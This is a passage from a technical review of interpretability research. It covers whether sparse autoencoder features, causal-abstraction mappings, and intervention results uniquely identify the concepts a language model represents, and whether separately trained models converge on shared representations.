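Sparsity can make this problem worse. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with features for both would have to use two of them on each mention of a pig. If it instead learns "pig" and "mammal except pig", it needs only one. Karvonen and colleagues measured this effect, known as feature absorption, on the first letters of words. A feature for words that start with S may fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%, because other features fire on those words instead. Someone who labels the feature "starts with S" from its strongest examples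 would not notice the missing words. A good label is therefore weak evidence that the concept is separate, since other features may represent part of it.

A label based on the input also does not show whether the model uses the feature. The evidence that it uses the Arabic and apostrophe features is that its predictions change when researchers remove them. This shows only that each feature's direction affects the output, and the effect may come from something in that direction other than the named concept.

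Labels describe one dictionary for one model, so they provide no evidence about whether a feature is reproducible. The correlation of 0.72 between Bricken and colleagues' two transformers provides some, but both models had a single layer, the same design and the same training data.

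## Whether sparse features are unique

Even if two models make identical predictions, their final layers can differ by an invertible linear map, such as the one that turns (F, L) into (F + L, L). Sparsity seemed to offer a way to remove this ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe a hope that SAEs would list every feature in a model, so that researchers could check, for example, that it will never lie. They point out that this hope seems to assume a single correct way to divide activations into features.

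A linear map does not affect an exact sparse code. Suppose x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and the code z gives the strength of each feature. If a second model's activation is Ax, then Ax = (AD)z, which has the same code with new directions. If the data allowed only one sparse code, both models would have the same features. In practice, an SAE minimises squared error and gives every direction the same length, and A changes both the errors and the lengths, so SAEs trained on the two models could still learn different features.

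### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose first that the dictionary D is known. Its spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If two different codes z and z′ each have at most k active features and rebuild the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of at most 2k columns must be dependent. This is impossible if

k < spark(D)/2,

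the condition for a unique code given in *Can we allow linear dependencies in the dictionary* (2013).

The three directions at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, because any two are independent but all three sum to zero. Therefore, only codes with one active feature are guaranteed to be unique. For example, d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃, so if negative strengths are allowed, a code with two active features can be replaced by a code with one.

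Finding the spark of a large dictionary can mean testing an enormous number of sets of columns. The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two columns, is much easier to compute. *Uniqueness Conditions for A Class of l0-Minimization Problems* (2013) restates a lemma that connects the two:

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ

A code with k active features is unique if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the dictionary's coherence. For example, a coherence of 0.1 gives a spark of at least 11, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 5 active features.

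In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time. To guarantee unique codes with 40 active features, the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions, would have to be below 0.013. No dictionary of that size can achieve this, because among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions some pair must have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.033. Even a coherence of 0.033 would guarantee uniqueness for only 15 active features. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that trained dictionaries often contain both a direction and its near-opposite, which makes the coherence close to 1.

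Low coherence is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, so codes that fail this test may still be unique. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes that the spark condition is generally much more permissive. If every set of 768 columns is linearly independent, the spark is 769, which guarantees uniqueness for codes with up to 384 active features. Opposite directions may also cause less ambiguity than the formula suggests, because an SAE that permits only positive strengths cannot replace d with a negative amount of its opposite. But all these conditions apply to exact reconstruction. SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so nearly dependent columns can also cause ambiguity.

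When the dictionary is unknown, the data must determine it too. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that they can if the true dictionary meets the spark condition and the samples are varied enough. Any other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs the samples with at most k active features is then the same up to order and scale. For a dictionary of m directions, the proof uses k × C(m, k) samples for each possible set of k active features, where C(m, k) is the number of such sets. With four directions and two active at a time, that is 12 samples for each of six pairs. With 4,096 directions and 40 active, there are more than 10⁹⁶ sets, so no body of text could contain them all. This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary.

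*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a more encouraging result for SAEs, that a TopK SAE with exactly k active features and no reconstruction error has a dictionary with a spark above 2k. But SAEs trained on language models have reconstruction error, so they don't meet the result's conditions.

### Two colours and two shapes

Even a unique dictionary may have the wrong features. Suppose a model represents red, blue, circle and square as directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The activation for a blue square is blue + square. A dictionary of the four separate concepts reconstructs this activation with two features of strength 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one direction for each combination, such as (blue + square)/√2, which also has length 1, is sparser because it needs only one feature, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

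The dictionary of separate concepts and the dictionary of combinations each have four directions and rebuild all four coloured shapes perfectly. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for the separate concepts and 1.41λ for the combinations, so the dictionary of combinations has the lower loss. But it is not disentangled, because each of its features depends on both colour and shape.

The uniqueness theorem does not solve this problem. Each activation lies along one of the four combined directions, so no other dictionary of four directions can reconstruct the data with one active feature at a time. Every training run could find these same combinations. The dictionary would then be statistically identifiable but not structurally identifiable, like the slope of the best-fitting straight line through data from a curve.

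This example depends on each concept being either fully present or absent. If the colour's strength could vary independently of the shape's, some activations might be 0.5 × blue + square. Features for combinations could not reconstruct these, because each one adds equal amounts of colour and shape. Varied samples therefore need to differ in feature strengths as well as in which features are active.

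The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes, which make six separate concepts but nine combinations. An SAE with six features has room only for the separate concepts, while one with nine can represent every combination. A larger dictionary can thus replace simple concepts with compound ones and still reduce the loss.

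### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested how much features depend on the seed by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changing only the initial weights. Because an SAE's features have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

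Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%. The features fell into two groups, one that matched closely and one that hardly matched at all. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

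Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91 for detection. The feature matched to it in the other SAE fired on punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27. A feature with a good description may therefore not appear in another training run, although shared features had better descriptions on average.

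Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. On GPT-2, SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, even at similar levels of sparsity. These differences help explain why earlier work, which used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, found that over 90% of features were shared.

The example of colours and shapes suggests one possible reason for the difference. With two active features allowed, a TopK SAE can rebuild the data perfectly with either dictionary, so its loss is the same for both. A sparsity penalty makes the losses differ, which leaves fewer equally good solutions. This would make the features more reproducible without making them closer to the separate concepts.

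Agreement between SAEs is informative only if they start from independent weights. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection was initialized with the same seed, so an earlier finding that features matched across adjacent layers probably depended on the shared seed. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with the archetypal SAE. Its runs appeared stable because they started from identical dictionaries, and the design had no advantage in getting runs to agree when they started from independent ones.

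### Incomplete and divisible dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature divides into simpler ones). They tested completeness by moving features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If adding a feature improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the smaller SAE had missed some information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the new feature probably duplicates something already there.

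They applied this method to eight SAEs for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Features from a larger SAE tended to improve a smaller SAE's reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all such features reduced the squared error by about 10%. The smaller SAEs were therefore incomplete. Other features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

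To test whether an SAE's features can be broken into simpler ones, researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts also resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned from the model's activations.

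Shi and colleagues report that a meta-SAE with 2,304 features explained 55% of the variance in 49,152 decoder directions, using about four features for each direction. This is strong evidence that many directions share components, but almost half of the variance remained unexplained. They add that the meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights and does not test activations or interventions, so it cannot show which units the language model uses. The meta-SAE's features also come from a sparsity objective, so they could themselves be combinations of simpler features.

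Seeds made less difference in the study by Shi and colleagues, who report that 94% of the features in one SAE with 3,072 features had a close match in a second SAE of the same size. A dictionary can therefore be fairly reproducible at one size without being complete or atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a canonical set of features, so researchers should choose the size that suits the task.

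### What happens to features that do not recur

If a feature fails to reappear in another run, that run may still capture the same information but divide it differently among its features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested this by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

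On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The 10% figure is much lower than Paulo and Belrose's proportion of unshared features, partly because a feature can be missing from one other run without being missing from nearly all of them.

Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of features to zero and replaced the model's activations with the resulting reconstructions. Removing stable features reduced the accuracy of the reconstruction and of next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features.

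Descriptions of unstable features also contained the word "substring" more often than those of stable features (39% versus 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% versus 32%). So features that represent more than fragments of spelling were more likely to recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared types of SAE at the same layer and with the same number of features:

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
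|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9 | 11.8 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2 | 3.8 |

ReLU with a penalty gives more reproducible features than TopK, but it needed almost three times as many active features at nearly equal reconstruction quality. More training did not remove the instability in the main TopK SAE, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

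The unstable features of different SAEs covered similar subspaces, even though the individual features did not recur. A subspace fitted to one SAE's unstable features captured those of another almost as well as a subspace fitted to the other SAE itself. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often use different axes within a shared region. That region is large, since the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space. A random subspace of that size would already capture about 60% of the variance in evenly spread directions.

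Gerasimov and colleagues showed how such a choice of axes could arise, using artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and another 20 had directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly with every seed, but a typical feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the whole dictionary has a spark of at most 3, and the classical guarantee covers only one active feature. The SAEs still recovered most of the dictionary when eight features were active at once, so one ambiguous region can make the guarantee inapplicable without making every feature ambiguous. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features in language models arise this way.

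When a model represents a concept as a curve, such as a timeline of years, several sets of directions can cover it. A mismatch between individual features therefore need not mean that the timeline is missing. Shi and colleagues cite work by Bhalla and colleagues in which SAE directions matched poorly overall but better within the curve for a single concept.

The share of stable features also distinguishes trained models from models with random weights, which average scores for automated descriptions often fail to do. Most features from a GPT-2 with random weights were unstable. However, all 96 SAEs in the main experiment used activations from one language model, so these results do not show whether another model would have the same features.

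### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate runs produce approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and sign of the features. They require both because two runs can produce the same dictionary but activate different features for the same input.

Suppose an activation is the sum for two objects, a red circle and a blue square. A red square and a blue circle give the same sum. With the dictionary of combinations, one encoder could activate the features for the first pair and another could activate those for the second. Both would use the same four directions and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Nelson and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem: for some dictionaries, any encoder that meets certain conditions can be matched in accuracy by another encoder with different active features.

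To rule out such cases, they adapt the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sparse vector z. A small δ means that any few directions behave almost as if they were at right angles. The classical condition applies to every possible set of features, which makes it impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues apply it only to features active on either of two inputs drawn from the data. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this condition have similar dictionaries and codes if their reconstruction error is low and the data are sufficiently varied. The remaining differences disappear as the reconstruction error approaches zero.

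They changed the standard TopK design in three steps. First they allowed negative strengths, so that one direction could represent both a feature and its opposite. Then they added a penalty for violating their condition, and finally they replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. The table shows the average cosine similarity of matched directions and the share of features active in either run that were active in both.

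| Design | Artificial data, directions | Artificial data, active features | Pythia-160M, directions | Pythia-160M, active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the added penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The final design was almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data made from 4,096 random directions. On Pythia-160M, it was slightly less reproducible than ordinary TopK, even though it rebuilt activations more accurately. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure failed to find the best solution. The simplest change, allowing negative strengths, worked best on the language model. With 40 features active in each run, it raised the number that the runs had in common from about 23 to 31.

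Greater agreement did not make the features better at predicting labelled concepts. All four designs were about 91% accurate on an SAEBench test of predicting a label from a few features.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from features that had recurred across many sparse autoencoders (SAEs). After brief further training, the dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable features. However, some features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that the less stable directions also help with reconstruction.

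### More features than dimensions

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied whether an SAE can recover the true features when a model has more features than dimensions. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), because the last two partly cancel. The best SAE of the kind they analyse gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

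A better encoder could not fix this, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce exactly the same activation. Choosing the sparsest explanation gives a unique answer, but that answer is wrong in this case.

Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers the true features as these become extremely rare, because almost no input then has more than one. If the SAE has as many features as there are true ones, the solution is also unique. If a model has 4,096 features and an average of 0.1 are active per token, each appears on only about one token in 41,000. But SAEs for real models typically have dozens of features active on every token. The analysis also assumes that the encoder and decoder share their weights, with no thresholds and no sparsity penalty, so it does not set a limit for all SAE designs.

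A sparsity penalty could also lead an SAE to split a cluster into many features even if the cluster had no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two directions.

Superposition also limits what linear identifiability theorems can show. Theorems that use a linear map to recover the factors behind the data require at least as many dimensions as factors, because a linear map cannot recover 4,096 independent strengths from 768 numbers. Roeder and colleagues' theorem still holds because it compares two final-layer representations with the same number of dimensions, but it does not identify the larger set of features that may share those dimensions.

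A nonlinear readout can recover features better than a linear one when the features are rare. Shi and colleagues note that if two features share one dimension, any linear readout leaves at least half of each one's variance unexplained, while a readout with ReLU becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer. To recover every combination of k active features with one linear map, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k², whereas with sparse optimisation it can grow roughly in proportion to k. Both results assume that the feature directions are already known, but an SAE has to learn them from the activations.

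## What interventions add to the evidence

Probes and sparse autoencoders describe the activations a model produces from ordinary text, where a concept such as *in France* often correlates with other properties, such as the spelling of a name. An intervention changes the activation while keeping the text fixed, so any difference in the output must come from that change. This makes interventions better evidence of what the model uses.

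Researchers intervene in three main ways:

- Deleting a direction removes an activation's component along it, or sets that component to an average value. If the model then fails in the expected way, it relied on something in that direction. If nothing happens, the model may not use the direction, or it may have the same information elsewhere.
- Adding a direction pushes the activation towards a concept. If the output follows, later layers respond to that direction, but the model may never move activations that way by itself.
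- Swapping replaces all or part of an activation with its value from another input. The second input gives researchers a definite prediction to check. Swapping whole activations, as in the beaker experiment, shows where information is but not which direction carries it.

Swapping activations along a single direction can also mislead. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for places in France and 0 for other places, but later layers ignore it. The second raises the score of French answers, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. An experimenter takes the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from a French place's activation and swaps it into another place's activation. This changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which raises the score of French answers. The diagonal then seems to represent France, although the model never uses it.

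*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about such "dormant pathways". Makelov and colleagues argued that activating them can misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends swapping from single concepts to whole algorithms. Researchers use it to test whether the variables in a human-written algorithm correspond to parts of a neural network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying such a network to studying the weather or an economy, where people try to describe many small variables with a few large ones.

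Suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A person might compute P (the first pair matches) and Q (the second pair matches), then check whether P equals Q. For the items A A B C, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "no". For D E F F, P is false. Copying that value into the first case makes P and Q both false, so the algorithm answers "yes". If some part of the network represents P, copying that part's state from the second run into the first should also change the network's answer to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree.

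P need not have neurons of its own. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map φ to the activations, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h₁) with some coordinates taken from φ(h₂))

Distributed alignment search, a common method, requires φ to be essentially a rotation and trains it so that the network matches the algorithm as often as possible.

### Many explanations for one small network

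Méloux and colleagues tested whether these methods give a unique answer, using networks small enough that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes "A or B" and "A and B", then checks whether the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true.

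They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Part of this ambiguity comes from the choice of threshold that divides a neuron's activations into 0 and 1. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A threshold of 0.3 makes it an OR gate, while a threshold of 0.7 makes it an AND gate.

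Interventions did not resolve the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations, and both reached 100% interchange accuracy. Together, the algorithms had 159 perfect mappings onto the network's neurons.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Language models use their neurons for far more tasks, which might reduce the number further, but nobody can enumerate the explanations of a network that large.

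Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network. The ambiguity matters more for claims about concepts, because one explanation of the XOR network may include the concept "A or B" while another does not, and both can pass every swap.

### Maps that do the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem becomes extreme if φ can be any invertible function. One can then align a network that solves a task with practically any algorithm that solves it, and every swap will turn out as the algorithm predicts. The theorem assumes that:

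- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

Since each input has its own activation, φ can in effect identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and write it into a coordinate reserved for that variable. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can map the result to an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers would attribute to the network, much as a large probe can memorise random tags.

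Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given a text about Juana and Kristi that ends "Kristi gave it to", a model should predict "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a nonlinear φ, interchange accuracy reached 100% even on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to perfect accuracy only after full training.

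The choice of map can also change conclusions about where a network represents something. On the task with two pairs of items, nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, but linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones. Someone who used only linear maps might conclude that the third layer no longer represented P and Q.

Requiring φ to be linear avoids the theorem, but it assumes the network represents the algorithm's variables linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out. One argument for linear maps is that each layer reads the residual stream through matrices. Sutter and colleagues also find the linear hypothesis intuitive, because the success of linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely, but they say they cannot justify that intuition formally. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy,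 so they may have learned part of the task.

A map can be tested on new inputs without assuming that it is linear. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a map trained on some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

### Steering without detection

Interventions on SAE features raise a further difficulty because an SAE detects a feature with one set of weights and writes its direction with another. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this difference in a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activations, matched each known feature to the dictionary direction with the highest absolute cosine similarity, and intervened on that direction.

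In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features matched a direction with a similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matched directions, with similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never became active when their features were present, so deleting those directions had no effect on the features.

The network had stored each of these features as the opposite of another feature, and the SAE had learned one direction for both. Because the SAE allows only positive strengths, monitoring it reveals one feature of each pair and misses the other. But steering the network with a negative value for the same direction did produce the missed feature. In one case, this intervention changed the output for that feature 310 times as much as the average output for the others.

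This result is partly due to ignoring the sign, since a signed comparison would have shown that the SAE had no matching direction for the missed features. Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of well-matched features are causally inert, is also misleading because it refers to 17 of 22 pairs in a deliberately poor SAE, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as meeting the 0.90 standard. In a rerun, 3 of 18 well-matched features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the better one had directions that never fired. On GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts met a looser standard, and one of those had a direction that never fired. The audit is therefore better evidence that steering and detection can give different results than of how often they do.

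### Different settings, different circuits

Researchers looking for circuits in a language model cannot test every subset of its parts, so they estimate how much each connection matters and keep the most important ones. This involves many choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted activation and how to measure the effect of the deletion. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven of these choices for GPT-2 small on the task of predicting who receives an object, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about how the model works.

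Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came from the early layers and a large circuit (41% of cases), followed by the late layers and a small circuit (28%). The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Using the same measure of damage throughout reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

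These figures combine circuits of very different quality. About a third had ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right on about half of the examples, roughly chance for a choice between two names. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, looking only at which layers they pointed to, disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The discovered circuits contain information about the model, but a single analysis is weak evidence for where a behaviour comes from. The study covers only one model and one task.

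### Concepts a model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report much better results for a particular kind of concept in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for directions in Anthropic's Claude models that make the model more likely to say a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would alter the final-layer activations at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix J. If g(y) is the unembedding of a token y, its direction at that layer is

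v_y = Jᵀg(y).

The dot product of v_y with an activation estimates how strongly the activation increases the model's tendency to output y. This method requires no labeled examples or trained dictionary, and each direction corresponds to a known word.

To test whether a model uses these directions in reasoning, the researchers chose questions with an unstated intermediate step. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains that word. They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything at right angles to both unchanged. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", for example, would become one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

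On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly, which is expected if the model identifies the animal first and then recalls how many legs it has. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction worked only because it partly overlapped with the direction for "8".

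The researchers also checked whether the same concept could be influencing the answer through other directions. They separately found a direction for each unstated concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it, then split that direction into two parts. One part was a combination of up to 25 word directions and accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the relevant word directions, its success rate fell to 6%.

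A single swap, replacing "France" with "China", also made the model give China's capital, language and continent in response to three different prompts. In 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps produced the predicted answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along other directions.

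Some tasks did not depend on these directions, even when they were active. When the model was given a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was among its active words whether it was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, or continuing the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so a concept can be readable during a task that does not use it.

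Deleting the ten most active word directions at each position had similarly uneven effects. Doing this across many layers reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its steps.

This is good evidence that Claude models use some concepts people can name, including concepts that never appear in their output. It does not show that people can name most of what the models represent. Gurnee and colleagues searched only for directions tied to words in the model's vocabulary, and combinations of those directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. Something other than those directions guides the model when it continues a Spanish passage, and it may or may not match a human concept.

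### What makes an intervention informative

An intervention that produces the expected answer may also change other things. For example, an edit that moves a city to France may also make the model reply in French. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance what should stay the same and measure whether it does. In the truth experiments, a direction derived only from likely and unlikely text made a model accept false translations, so a change in that answer was not specific to truth.

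An intervention's side effects are useful evidence when the proposed concept predicts them. A direction that only made the word "Beijing" more likely could give the right answer about a capital, but not about a language or a continent. The more varied the effects, the harder it is for a direction with a narrower meaning to produce them all.

The test cases should also differ from those used to find the direction or map, in any respect that the direction or map could have exploited. Testing with new sentences but the same names would not have exposed the failure that Sutter and colleagues found. A random-weights baseline shows how well the map can do by itself.

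Even so, two explanations may predict the same outputs for every intervention anyone has tried. Choosing between them requires an intervention for which their predictions differ. In the XOR network, that might mean changing "A or B" while leaving "A but not B" and "B but not A" unchanged. If no such intervention exists, the network's behaviour gives no reason to say that it has one set of concepts rather than the other.

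## Why separately trained models might learn similar representations

When several sets of concepts explain one network equally well, other networks may help us choose among them. A concept that reappears in models with different designs and training runs is less likely to be an accident of one run. If two models made identical predictions, their final layers would have to agree up to a linear map. Real models don't make identical predictions, and their hidden layers could differ even if they did, so any agreement between real models needs an explanation.

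### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design, training objective or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The researchers compare texts and images to these shadows, and argue that good models of either should come to represent the world that produced both.

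To compare two models, they check which inputs each model places close together. For each of n inputs, they find the k nearest neighbours in both models. If these sets are N₁(i) and N₂(i) for input i, the score is the average over all inputs of

|N₁(i) ∩ N₂(i)| / k.

The nearest-neighbour score is 1 if the two models' neighbours always match, and about k/n for unrelated models, where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of points. Rotating a representation doesn't affect the score, but a general linear map can change which points are nearest. Two language models with identical predictions could therefore score below 1 if their representations differ by such a map.

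Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models, although they had not been trained on images.

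The highest scores were only about 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, the two models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score is noise or a major difference between the models.

### Neighbours, distances and chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large models can look similar by chance, because of both their width and their depth. When two wide models represent each input with thousands of coordinates but are compared on only about a thousand inputs, some of their coordinates will correlate by chance. This inflates measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two models' similarities between all pairs of inputs. Deeper models also have more chances of a high score, because researchers usually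 compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. If s is the real score and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

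(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14, for example.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of vision models in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues say their result refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised theory behind the hypothesis implies matching distances, which neighbour scores do not test. The remaining evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the theory makes. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear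 Structure* (2026) also describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to the neighbour score.

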